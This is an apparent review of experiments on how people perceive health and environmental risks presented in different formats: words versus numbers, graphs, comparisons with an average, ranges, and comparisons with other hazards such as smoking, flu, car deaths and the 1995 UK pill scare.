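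Replacing numbers with words can affect what people believe even more. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 heart patients information about a cholesterol drug. Some read that constipation was "common" and pancreatitis "rare", while others read the figures, 2.5% and 0.04%.

| Side effect | Actual risk | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the number |
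|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34% | 8% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2% |

Even patients who read the numbers greatly overestimated the risk, but verbal probability terms made the error several times larger. Language models use the same two words when they describe side effects.

How people translate a word into a number also depends on how researchers ask. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 54% of avalanche forecast users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, but only 18% did when they answered with a percentage chance. Professional forecasters who answered with a frequency did not differ from the users. So the exact estimates in the table are probably less dependable than the gap between them.

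Leaving out the probability doesn't seem to reassure people. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* (2024), women who read about hormone treatment for breast cancer without any probabilities rated its risk at 7.3 on average, compared with 6.4 for women who saw the probabilities in a picture. The format made no significant difference to their hypothetical decision about treatment.

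### Graphs that show only the people harmed

A graph can draw attention to the numerator more strongly than a sentence. In *Foreground:background salience*, Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003) told American students that 30 in 5,000 users of an ordinary toothpaste would develop serious gum disease, compared with 15 in 5,000 users of an improved one. The ordinary toothpaste cost $2.29, and the students said how much they would pay for the improved one. Some students saw only numbers, some saw a graph of just the people with gum disease, and others saw a graph of those people as part of all 5,000.

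| What the students saw | Experiment 1 (269 students) | Experiment 2 (414 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | $3.39 | $3.23 |
| Graph of the people harmed | $3.60 (asterisks) | $3.94 (bars) |
| Graph of the people harmed and everyone at risk | $2.99 (pie charts) | $3.12 (stacked bars) |

In the second experiment, students who saw the bars offered $1.65 above the ordinary price, compared with 83 cents for those who saw the stacked bars. The difference between asterisks and numbers in the first experiment could easily be chance (p = 0.09), so the evidence that such graphs exaggerate a risk relative to plain numbers comes mainly from the bars. In the pie charts, a slice of 15 in 5,000 was too thin to read. The stacked bars avoided this problem because they also showed the numbers, yet students who saw them still offered much less than those who saw the bars.

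All of these risks were below 1%. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Probability size matters*, asked 1,810 Americans to rate risks from 0.1% to 40% for an invented infection called Slibitis. For a 1% risk, for example, one group saw only 10 black circles, under a title that gave the total as 1,000 people. The other group also saw 990 white circles. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the risk at 3.8 on average and the second at 2.9, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap generally shrank as the risk grew, but it was still present for a 40% risk.

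What people said they would do about the infection changed much less. Okan and colleagues measured this by combining willingness to recommend a vaccine with support for spending on research and public education. The groups differed by only about 0.16 standard deviations, and they did not differ significantly at risks of 10% and above. In a second experiment with 1,931 people, the graphs had little influence on willingness to get a vaccine that cut the risk by 20%, but more influence when the vaccine cut it by 80%.

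The graphs of people harmed also gave readers a less accurate idea of very small risks. At 0.1%, only 30% of those who saw a single black circle chose the right range for the number of cases in a city of 100,000, compared with 64% of those who saw everyone at risk. The result reversed at 10% and 20%, but Okan and colleagues attribute this to their answer options. The correct answer was the highest option, so people who overestimated the risk still got it right. In the second experiment, participants gave actual numbers, and the graphs of people harmed did slightly worse at every size of risk. Many side effects that patients ask about are rare, so the results for small risks matter most here.

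### Rank against the average

Telling people how their risk compares with the average might help them make sense of an unfamiliar number, but it might also distract them from that number. The psychologist William Klein separately varied the size of people's hypothetical risk and whether it was above or below average. An above-average risk disturbed them more than a below-average one, but a numerically higher risk did not disturb them more than a lower one.

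Other researchers looked for the same effect with ordinary medical risks, where it would be a serious problem, and didn't find it. They gave people in the United States and Britain realistic, low figures for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Rank had no effect on how disturbed people were or on whether they intended to take precautions. The size of the risk did affect the Americans. However, of the 117 people who had read that their risk was above average, 44% later rated it as below average and another 32% as average. It is hard to know whether they didn't care about their rank or hadn't taken it in.

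Information about another group can also change how a risk feels. Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad, in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information* (2002), told 188 students about invented diseases, two of which affected 12% of women. Students rated women as less vulnerable to a disease if it affected 20% of men than if it affected 4%. They then had to say which of the two diseases a woman called Anna was more likely to have. Both were equally likely, but students tended to pick the one that was rarer in men. The first disease was chosen by 71% of students when it was the rarer one in men, and by 44% when the second was. For one of the diseases, the median figure students recalled for women was 10% if they had read 20% for men, and 12% if they had read 4%. For the other disease, the median was 12% either way, yet the ratings still differed, so faulty memory probably doesn't explain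 the whole effect.

Doctors and researchers disagree about whether to tell patients how their risk compares with the average. Those against worry that it will push people into treatment. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2007), in *"If I'm Better Than Average, Then I'm OK?"*, gave 249 women the same hypothetical risk of breast cancer but described it as above average to some and below average to others. The women in the above-average group were more interested in a preventive pill and thought it more beneficial, although the pill's benefit was the same for both groups. Those in favour reply that most patients will compare themselves with others anyway, and may do so wrongly if nobody tells them the average.

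A large Dutch experiment supports the second view, at least for side effects. Its 1,753 participants read three scenarios that each gave them a personal risk of a side effect: 38% for chemotherapy, 25% for a cholesterol drug and 17% for skin surgery. Some also saw an average that was 10 to 20 percentage points higher or lower. Being above or below average did not change how large the risk seemed, how frightening it was, or whether people would accept the treatment. In two of the scenarios, people who were above average gave slightly lower estimates of their own risk, perhaps because the lower average pulled their answers towards it. About three-quarters of participants said they would always want to see the average.

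The results may conflict partly because the studies asked about different kinds of risk. Fagerlin and colleagues asked about the risk of getting a disease, where being above average can sound like a reason to act. The Dutch participants were weighing the side effects of treatment for a disease they already had. On present evidence, it seems fairly safe to give the average beside a patient's own absolute risk. Telling patients only whether they are above or below average is harder to defend, because even a risk of 2 in 100,000 can be above average.

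### Ranges and strong emotions

An honest estimate often comes with a range, but few experiments have tested how ranges affect readers. Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates*, gave 240 adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical risk of bowel cancer, either as a single figure or as a range. The range made people more worried about cancer, especially if it appeared in text instead of a graphic or if they were not optimists by temperament. It also weakened the influence of information about the average person's risk. In a follow-up with 135 people and fuller explanations, text and graphics had similar effects. More worry isn't necessarily a mistake, since experts' uncertainty is real information about the risk.

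The choice of units may also affect how certain a range seems. University of Colorado Boulder's *How numbers can trick your brain* (2026) gives the example of a shop that expects to sell between 30 and 40 twelve-packs of soda. In cans, the same forecast spans 120 units instead of 10 and can feel much less certain. By analogy, "200 to 400 in 10,000" might seem vaguer than "2 to 4 in 100", but the example isn't about health, and the analogy needs testing before anyone relies on it.

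The European Food Safety Authority reviewed this literature before telling its staff how to write about uncertainty. The resulting *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes the field as under-researched and says that some of its advice is based on judgement because there was too little evidence.

Strong emotion can make people attend less to the probability, whatever its format. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median offer rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

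*Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) looked for the same pattern with relative risks. Heard and Rakow showed 85 students identical graphs, labelled as showing either the risk of lung cancer by years of smoking or the risk of car crashes by driving speed. Students rated lung cancer as riskier overall, which Heard and Rakow accept as reasonable because it may well be deadlier. But moving from the lower to the higher relative risk raised the ratings for cancer less than those for crashes, which is harder to justify. Still, the students responded to the numbers far more than the people facing the electric shock did. Part of the difference between cancer and crashes could also be due to the rating scale, because the cancer ratings started higher and had less room to rise.

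In a second study, 100 students and staff read the risks in a sentence, a table or a graph. Cancer ratings again rose less overall, and the pattern looked strongest for the sentence. But the differences between formats were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that a table or graph helps frightened readers attend to the numbers.

### How strong the evidence is

Making Numbers Meaningful reviewed 316 articles that compared ways of presenting health probabilities to patients or the public. It split each article into findings, each being the effect of one change of format on one outcome. At least two experts rated the credibility of each finding. The review called evidence "strong" only if two or more credible findings agreed and at least one of them was highly credible.

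Ancker and colleagues reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles on how well people identify, remember, compare, classify and calculate with single probabilities, and judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient. The findings are spread across ten kinds of format change and four groups of outcomes, so each combination has only about five on average, and those often compare different things. Only six findings compared words with numbers, and only five concerned ways of showing uncertainty. The experiments contradict each other on some simple questions. For example, one found that people recalled rates per 100 or 1,000 slightly better than percentages, and another found the reverse.

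Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose. Their project also checked 35 recommendations from two 2021 reviews for writers of patient decision aids. Some had strong support across several tasks, but the evidence for others was mixed, weak or missing.

Current advice to clinicians is simpler than this. In *How to better communicate medical numbers* (2025), the journalist Gary Schwitzer quotes the conclusion of a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* whose authors include Angela Fagerlin. The advice is to use numbers instead of words such as "rare", keep denominators consistent, discuss absolute rather than relative risks, and give context for unfamiliar kinds of data. The advice on denominators and absolute risks is well supported. The advice against words rests on fewer comparisons, though the gap Knapp and colleagues found between 34%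 and 8% is hard to dismiss. The advice on context is the least settled of the four, as the experiments on rank show.

Readers' numeracy affects some of these results but not others. In an earlier review, *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, Peters argues that less numerate people rely more on emotion, mood and trust than on the numbers. In the Dutch experiment, they were less likely to repeat the risk they had just read and more likely to answer "50%", which may just mean "I don't know". But numeracy changed neither how people responded to the average nor the "1 in X" effect. OBHDP (2024), a journal's research newsletter, describes four studies in which more numerate people gave absolute differences less weight in some tasks and more in others. Writers therefore can't assume that a format that misleads less numerate readers is safe for everyone else.

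### What these designs cannot show

When two formats produce different answers, at least one group must be misjudging the risk, but researchers often can't tell which, because there is no correct answer to a question such as how much to pay for a toothpaste that spares 15 people in 5,000 from gum disease. Questions that test objective understanding have right answers, which is one reason to trust their results more than ratings of worry or willingness to pay when deciding which format is fairer.

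Most participants also had nothing at stake. They imagined a disease, sometimes an invented one, and reported what they would do. None of the comparisons that Akl and colleagues reviewed measured actual behaviour. In Okan and colleagues' experiments, the graphs changed intentions far less than they changed perceived risk, and the effect on behaviour could be smaller still. Pighin and colleagues did observe real choices, but with only £1 at stake. Inventing a disease keeps prior beliefs from affecting the results, but real patients have such beliefs. Someone whose mother had a stroke won't read a stroke risk of "1 in 1,000" the way a student reads the same figure for an invented disease such as Slibitis.

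Finally, the participants read one fixed message and answered questions about it. In Okan and colleagues' experiments, the graph was no longer visible when participants answered, so their answers depended partly on memory. Someone using an AI assistant can scroll back to the figure or ask "out of how many people?", which might correct a misleading first impression, but only if the person thinks to ask.

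## Experiments on comparing one hazard with another

When a writer compares one hazard with another, what readers already believe about the second affects how they see the first. "A tenth of the risk of smoking" may reassure a smoker and alarm someone whose father died of lung cancer. The best-known advice on choosing the second hazard came from practitioners' experience, and researchers began to test it around 1990.

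### The 1988 ranking

That advice comes from *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988), a guide for managers of American chemical plants. A new federal law required the plants to disclose more about their chemicals, and managers had to explain the risks to worried neighbours. According to Sandman, the client mostly wanted the tables of risk statistics in the appendices, and the three authors wrote the rest to soften them. One chapter, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, sorts comparisons into five ranks, using examples about an invented pollutant, air toxic X.

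| Rank | Comparator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | the same risk at another time, a legal standard, or another estimate of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than before we installed scrubbers |
| 2 | the risk of not acting, another solution, or the same risk in another place | Burning the waste carries a risk of x, and burying it a risk of y |
| 3 | the risk at its peak, or the same harm from all sources | The plant would raise the town's yearly lung cancer cases from 500 to 500.15 |
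| 4 | costs, benefits, workers' risks, or other causes of the same disease | X causes far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | an unrelated hazard | X is less risky than your drive to this meeting |

The authors say that the order rests on experience. It reflects how residents will react to a comparison from a company they may distrust. High-ranking comparisons strike even sceptical listeners as relevant, while low-ranking ones look like an attempt to decide for them whether the risk is acceptable. The ranking doesn't address whether listeners end up with a better idea of the size of the risk. For example, comparisons with a legal standard are in the top rank, although a legal limit is not a measure of risk, as the example of the cans of diet drink showed.

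The chapter's classic bad example is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than driving there, or than the cigarettes some of them smoked during the break. Some comparisons in the fifth rank are worse than others. Comparing the plant with food additives is unhelpful but fairly harmless. Comparing it with driving without a seatbelt is likely to infuriate people, because they choose and control that risk and can't control the plant. Peanut butter, which can contain the natural carcinogen aflatoxin, may be an even worse comparison, since parents don't think of it as dangerous and will feel patronised. Even so, according to the chapter, a low-ranking comparison is sometimes the only way to make a point.

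### Early tests

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) ran the first test, reported in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four groups of people how acceptable they found 14 statements, which had been written as examples of the manual's categories. The speaker was the imaginary manager of a plant that handled ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, notes that this was true of all seven measures of acceptability.

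People rated the comparison with unrelated risks relatively favourably, which surprised two of the people who wrote the ranking. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) recalled in a published comment, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, that an editorial in *Nature* had called such comparisons "the kindergarten of risk", and conceded that this sort of criticism may have been misplaced.

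Slovic and colleagues also gave reasons for caution. Participants had imagined advising a manager who was about to address a concerned but peaceful community, and the researchers expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with more hostile audiences. The statement about unrelated risks was also unusually modest, because the manager explained that the comparison was meant only to put the risk in context. People might have reacted differently if the manager had told residents that the risk was therefore acceptable. Each kind of comparison was also represented by a single statement, so its rating may depend on how well that statement was written.

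Johnson's 2003 study repeated the test in a scenario with conflict to address the first of these objections. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* (Murakami, Nakatani and Oki, 2016) describes the earlier research on chemicals as showing no correlation between people's preferences and the ranking.

### The asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues supported their warning with an experiment. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to play jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation for a school. Every juror read that attending the school for three years added 0.23 in a million to a pupil's lifetime risk of death. The jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and decided whether the company was guilty of exposing people to an unreasonable risk.

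One group received only this information. A second group also saw a table of lifetime deaths per million people, which listed 88,000 from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink containing saccharin, 41 from chest X-rays, 11 from peanut butter and 4 from living in a brick house. The school came last, with 0.23. An expert for the company explained the table and said they would not be concerned if their own family attended the school.

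A third group saw all of this and then a critique by an expert for the school. The expert pointed out that an average hides peaks, such as those during repair work. The expert's more fundamental objection, which the National Academies also make, was that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. The expert thought this especially true of children who have no choice about where they go to school.

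| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk and the table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk, the table and the critique | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison sharply reduced both the risk ratings and the guilty verdicts, and the critique restored them almost exactly. When the 30 people in the first group later saw the table and answered again, 21 lowered their risk rating and nobody raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. People may have been reluctant to reverse a decision they had just made.

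The critique restored the risk ratings as well as the verdicts, which is odd because the school's expert offered no higher estimate and even granted that the risk might be very low. Jurors who found the critique convincing had a good reason to return to a guilty verdict, since the size of a risk doesn't settle whether a company may impose it on children. They had much less reason to go back to rating 0.23 in a million near the middle of the scale. It seems that the table gave jurors a better sense of the risk's size but also swayed their judgment of whether the company could impose it, and that the critique undid both effects. The jurors may instead have used "risk" to mean more than the probability, as people often do.

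About 16 of the 30 jurors in the first group found the company guilty, compared with 8 of the 27 in the second. The experiment was so small that three more guilty votes in the second group would have halved the gap. The second group also read the table and the expert's personal reassurance together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The table had familiar faults too, since every comparator was a larger risk than the school and the exposures ranged from three years to a lifetime. Slovic and colleagues call the trial artificial and the arguments abbreviated, and regard such studies as demonstrations.

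Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, sought to replicate and extend the asbestos trial experiment. In psychology, "inoculation" means preparing people for a criticism so that it affects them less. Johnson observed that people had promoted and criticised risk comparisons far more than they had tested them. Repeating an imaginary trial can show whether its result is stable, but not what jurors would do after weeks of evidence about a real school.

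### The Fukushima food survey

The largest test of the ranking took place in Japan. In March 2011, an accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station contaminated food with radioactive caesium. The doses from food were small even in the first year, but some people far from Fukushima refused to eat anything produced there.

In December 2015, Murakami and colleagues surveyed 9,249 adults online in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka. Everyone read the current yearly dose from caesium in the local diet, which was 0.0016 mSv in Fukushima, 0.0010 in Tokyo and 0.0007 in Osaka. Some people read only this. The others also read one of 14 additions, most of them comparisons that experts had often used since the nuclear accident. Some additions converted the dose into a lifetime chance of fatal cancer (0.004 in 100,000 for a year's food in Tokyo) or lost life expectancy (17 seconds).

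To measure subjective understanding, Murakami and colleagues then asked participants whether they intuitively understood the level of risk. To measure objective understanding, they asked how the chance of dying of cancer from a year's exposure to caesium compared with the annual chance of dying in a traffic accident. The options were higher, about the same, a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth (the correct answer).

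The results below are odds ratios, with the dose alone as the reference. If 20% of the people who saw only the dose felt they understood the risk, an odds ratio of 3 would mean that about 43% of those who also saw the addition felt they did. All the ratios for subjective understanding were statistically significant. In the other two columns, an asterisk marks the significant ones.

| Added to the dose | Rank in 1988 | Felt they understood | Answered correctly | Thought the risk large |
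|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food standard | 1 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| No clear effects seen below 100 mSv | 1 | 2.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Dose from food in 1964, after bomb tests | 1 | 2.06 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Doses in other prefectures | 2 | 2.02 | 0.81 | 1.38* |
| Natural radiation | 3 | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Return flight from Tokyo to New York | 4 | 2.59 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Arsenic in rice and seaweed | 4 | 2.32 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
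| Smoking | 5 | 3.08 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Cancer risk | none | 2.25 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Cancer risk and all cancer deaths | 3 | 2.11 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Cancer risk and arsenic | 4 | 2.56 | 1.14 | 1.46* |
| Cancer risk and smoking | 5 | 2.81 | 1.55* | 0.90 |
| Lost life expectancy | none | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lost life expectancy and smoking | 5 | 2.40 | 0.82 | 1.21 |

Every addition made people more likely to feel that they understood the risk, including the two that contained no comparison. A bare figure of 0.001 mSv means so little to most people that almost any second fact seems to help. Only comparing the cancer risk with the risk from smoking made them more likely to answer correctly. Comparing the dose alone with smoking had the strongest effect on whether people felt they understood, but almost no effect on whether they answered correctly. At most about 42% of people in any group chose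 the right answer, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Among people who were more inclined than average to see radiation as an unknown risk, the statement about 100 mSv roughly quadrupled the odds of feeling informed (odds ratio 4.10) but reduced the odds of a correct answer (0.72). That statement belongs to the top rank of the 1988 list. The drop in correct answers could be due to chance, since Murakami and colleagues tested many combinations. But the general gap between feeling informed and answering correctly doesn't depend on this subgroup, and it is a reason to be careful with patients' ratings of chatbot answers.

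The question about traffic deaths is a weak test of understanding. It is a risk comparison too, so people needed some idea of how many die on the roads. The correct answer was also the smallest option, so someone who wrongly thought the caesium carried no risk would probably have chosen it. The question therefore can't fully separate understanding from reassurance. If the smoking comparison had worked only by reassuring people, though, fewer of them should have called the risk large. The odds ratio for calling it large was 0.90, which is too close to 1 and too uncertain to show much reassurance.

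Murakami and colleagues consider pairing cancer risk with smoking the most promising approach for the general public. The result looks fairly solid, since a rough calculation from its confidence interval (1.18 to 2.03) suggests it would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 14 additions tested. But only about 300 people, all in Tokyo, saw this message, so the survey can't show how it would work in Fukushima, where people had most reason to care.

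It is also unclear whether the smoking comparison caused the improvement. It had no such effect when paired with the dose alone or with lost life expectancy. The four additions that gave the cancer risk had the four highest ratios for correct answers, though three of them were not individually significant. This makes sense because the question asked about the chance of dying, and only these four messages stated it. Murakami and colleagues say the reasons for the advantage are unclear, but suggest that people may benefit from having both an actual risk and a familiar comparator. That is plausible, but they didn't test the pairing directly against the cancer risk alone.

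The smoking figure is probably too high. Participants read that the cancer risk from smoking corresponds to about 1,000 to 2,000 mSv a year. At the 4% per sievert that Murakami and colleagues used for caesium, each year of smoking would add 4 to 8 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Thirty years would add more than 100 points, which is impossible. The figure is more believable as a total for a lifetime of smoking. The smoking comparison was the only message that improved objective understanding, but exaggerating the risk of smoking would have made the caesium risk look even smaller and pushed participants towards the smallest option, which was the correct one.

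Two additions to the message made people more likely to think the risk was large. One gave the doses in other prefectures, perhaps because it reminded people in Tokyo and Osaka of Fukushima. The other compared the cancer risk with that from arsenic in rice and seaweed. The message put arsenic at about 0.2 mSv a year, some 200 times the dose from caesium in Tokyo, which should have made the caesium less worrying to anyone comparing only the sizes. But arsenic is a well-known poison, and mentioning it may have made people more worried about the caesium too. Both results were barely statistically significant, and neither is strong evidence by itself.

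Murakami and colleagues found no sign of the resentment that the ranking predicts when an accident's fallout is compared with a voluntary habit like smoking. None of the additions significantly changed how accurate people thought the information was or how many rejected it as highly inaccurate. Smokers and non-smokers responded similarly to the smoking comparison, although IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder*, which discusses a radon chart marked in cigarettes, warns that the two groups may perceive such a scale differently.

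Trust in the government and evacuation were related to people's answers at least as strongly as the messages were. People who trusted the central government had 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly, about the same as the effect of the best message. The odds of calling the risk large were almost six times as high among Fukushima evacuees as among people in Osaka. Murakami and colleagues didn't assign trust or evacuation, so these differences may have other causes.

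They also warn that comparisons other than the cancer and smoking pair could lead people to overestimate the risk. This warning goes further than their results, because most of those comparisons had no detectable effect on objective understanding.

### Flu as a comparator for COVID-19

Flu seems a natural comparison for COVID-19, because people know it and it harms them in a similar way. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, tried this comparison in Britain in mid-2020 while designing a display of a person's chance of dying if infected. In their interviews, 7 of 8 people said a comparison with seasonal flu was useful and understandable, but 5 of 6 people found risks of accidental injury irrelevant.

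Freeman and colleagues then showed 2,500 people one of five displays with a hypothetical risk between 0.01% and 20%. Two of the displays were identical except that one included the person's chance of dying from flu. People rated on a seven-point scale whether such a result would make them more concerned about COVID-19 than about flu. The average rating was 4.59 with the flu comparison and 4.41 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

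The flu comparison did slightly worse on some measures. People rated that display as a little less effective at communicating, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In an exploratory analysis, they were also less likely to work out how many of 10,000 people with the same result would die (odds ratio 0.72), even though the display still showed the answer. Adding a number to a display gives people another figure they can mistake for the right one.

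The analysis that found no effect pooled people who saw a COVID-19 risk of 0.01% with people who saw 20%. A flu comparison might sensibly reduce concern in the first group and raise it in the second, and the two effects could cancel out. Still, nothing in the experiment supports the interviewees' enthusiasm.

Comparing a risk with a description of a person had a much larger effect. In the interviews, people rarely used numbers unless asked, and instead described the kind of person who was at high or low risk. In a survey of 700 people, Freeman and colleagues therefore attached descriptions to the risks, and for one group they deliberately mismatched the two. That group rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man, although the second number was 200 times larger. However, the numbers were absurd for those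 men, and anyone who knew how COVID-19 affected old people had good reason to doubt them.

A description of a person can show readers what a high or low risk looks like for the same hazard, if the description fits the number. Freeman and colleagues recommend describing several such people across a range of risks, with their ages and health conditions, rather than listing a person's other risks. They advise against stating how someone's risk ranks in the population. Of 8 people asked about such statements, 3 misread them as absolute risks, for example by taking "75% of people have a higher risk than you" to mean their own risk was 75%.

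### Car deaths and vaccine side effects

Many people want risk information to persuade, at least when it concerns other people's behaviour. In Freeman and colleagues' last survey, 63% leaned towards a national COVID-19 tool that would change people's behaviour over one that would only inform them. A trial of vaccine messages shows how well a comparison can persuade.

Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, told 8,998 adults in the United States and Britain about an imaginary vaccine that carried a small risk of serious blood clots. Some people, chosen at random, also saw the label "very low risk" beside the number. Independently of the label, a third of participants saw the risk compared with motor vehicle deaths, a third saw it compared with COVID-19 deaths, and the rest saw no comparison. Everyone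 then said whether they would take the vaccine.

| Addition | Change in the share willing, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low risk" | +3.0 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Deaths in motor vehicles | +2.4 | 0.001 to 4.7 |
| Deaths from COVID-19 | +0.8 | −1.6 to 3.2 |
| Label and motor vehicles together | +6.1 | 2.8 to 9.5 |

About 65% of people were willing without the additions. The trial doesn't show that one comparator works better than the other, because the confidence intervals overlap too much, and the effect of motor vehicles is barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.049). The result for motor vehicles still surprised Sudharsanan and colleagues, who had expected COVID-19 to be the more powerful comparator. It is the disease the vaccine prevents, and in 2020 it killed 170 in 100,000 Americans, compared with 12 in 100,000 for motor vehicles. They suggest that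 people had a firmer sense of the danger of driving than of a new disease.

If that effect is real, it is awkward, because car deaths have no bearing on whether to be vaccinated. Someone making that choice needs to weigh the risk of a clot against the risk from COVID-19 without the vaccine. The comparison also sets serious clots, which are not always fatal, against deaths, and the risk from a vaccine against the risk from a year of traffic.

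Sudharsanan and colleagues wanted to reduce vaccine hesitancy and describe their additions as nudges. They measured how willing people were to be vaccinated and how safe they thought the vaccine was, but not whether they understood the chance of a clot. Perceived safety rose slightly, in the same pattern as willingness. The additional people willing to be vaccinated may have understood for the first time how rare clots were, or they may just have been calmed by the mention of something more dangerous. A public health agency might not mind which, but in the second case the comparison influenced people's decisions without helping them understand the risk.

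### How far the ranking survives

In 2001, Sandman admitted that later research had not supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by its advice about the worst comparisons. He thought these fail, especially when people are already angry, because they compare a hazard that outrages people with one that doesn't.

In the Fukushima survey, the comparison with smoking provoked no detectable backlash, which seems to count against Sandman's advice. But the participants were answering a questionnaire almost five years after the accident, in return for reward points, and researchers had written the messages. Sandman and his co-authors were advising companies on how to address the people they had put at risk. People who accept a comparison from a university might still be enraged by the same comparison from the owner of the power station. An assistant that answers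 a question about food is closer to the university's position, so it has little reason to avoid comparisons with smoking or driving merely because the 1988 list puts them last.

The ranking has no support as a guide to what helps people understand a risk. None of the first-rank comparisons in the Fukushima survey improved objective understanding, and the only message that did used a fifth-rank comparator. The best-supported form is an absolute risk with a familiar comparator beside it, though the evidence comes mainly from a few hundred people in Tokyo and relies on a flawed question. People find a comparator relevant when it is close to the original hazard, as they did with flu, but the experiments don't show that it leaves them better informed.

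The 1988 advice holds up best in its warning against using a comparison to argue that a risk is acceptable. In the asbestos trial, the table came with an expert's assurance that nobody need worry, and it influenced verdicts even though the size of the risk couldn't settle them. Comparisons also mislead when people already fear the other hazard, as may have happened with arsenic, or when the other hazard affects a decision it is irrelevant to, as may have happened with car deaths. A writer who needs an unrelated hazard to convey a very small number can at least tell readers, as the disclaimer in Roth and colleagues' test did, that the comparison is meant only to show the size of the risk.

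## What happened when risk comparisons reached the public

Most of the experiments recorded what people said they would do, but public scares can show what people actually did, because there are records of births, abortions and supermarket sales. Almost everyone hears the news in the same week, so researchers have no group that missed it to use as a comparison. They have to estimate what would have happened without the news, usually from other years or from products it didn't concern. If behaviour changes just after an announcement and not at the same point in other years, the announcement probably caused the change. But since nobody heard a better wording, this can't show that one would have prevented the change.

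### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with other brands. These "third-generation" pills contained one of two newer hormones, gestodene or desogestrel. About 1.5 million British women, half of all pill users, took them, according to The Pharma Letter's *Panic follows UK's oral contraceptive warning*. The committee told women to keep taking the pill and to see their doctor, preferably before the end of their current cycle.

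"Twice the risk" met the conditions for a valid equivalence, because it concerned the same outcome over the same period in similar women, but it gave no baseline. The Ferret (2021), a Scottish fact-checking service, cites a later study that found 6 extra clots a year attributable to the pill per 10,000 women on an older type, and 14 per 10,000 on pills with desogestrel. Haslett (2021), in *The contraceptive pill is having a PR crisis*, puts the risk without the pill at 2 in 10,000. The totals are therefore 8 and 16 in 10,000 a year, a doubling that adds 8 cases per 10,000 women. Accounts of the original 1995 studies usually give lower figures, of about 1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000.

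The warning should also have included the risk of a clot in pregnancy for comparison. Haslett gives this risk as 1 to 2 in 1,000, or 10 to 20 in 10,000. A woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill and became pregnant therefore gained little or no protection from clots, and on the 1995 figures she increased her risk.

The Independent reported an Office for National Statistics study that found 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected. These figures depend on the baseline, and comparing 1996 with 1995 gives 26,000 more conceptions and about 13,600 more abortions. The abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 the following June.

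Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, made the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of the warning. They compared the change between the months before and after October 1995 with the change a year earlier. Over five months, conceptions rose by 7.4% (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 10.7) and abortions by 9.5% (4.2 to 15.1). When they repeated the analysis for years without a warning, they found no significant change after October 1996 or October 1997, and a rise in conceptions of at most 2% after October 1993. The 1995 increase was between 8% and 11% for women under 30, but only 2.8% for women of 36 and over, a rise that could be due to chance. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a scare about a drug that younger women are more likely to take.

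So the warning and its publicity very probably caused the rise. How they did so is less clear, because the evidence on pill use conflicts. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* mentions a Bristol survey in which 12% of women stopped taking the pill immediately. But The Pharma Letter's *Sharp fall in pill spend after UK scare* (1996) reported that total pill prescriptions stayed the same, while use of third-generation pills fell by nearly 60%. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997), a study of general practice records, also found that most of the change was a switch to older types. The share of women with no pill prescription six months later was the same as in the previous year.

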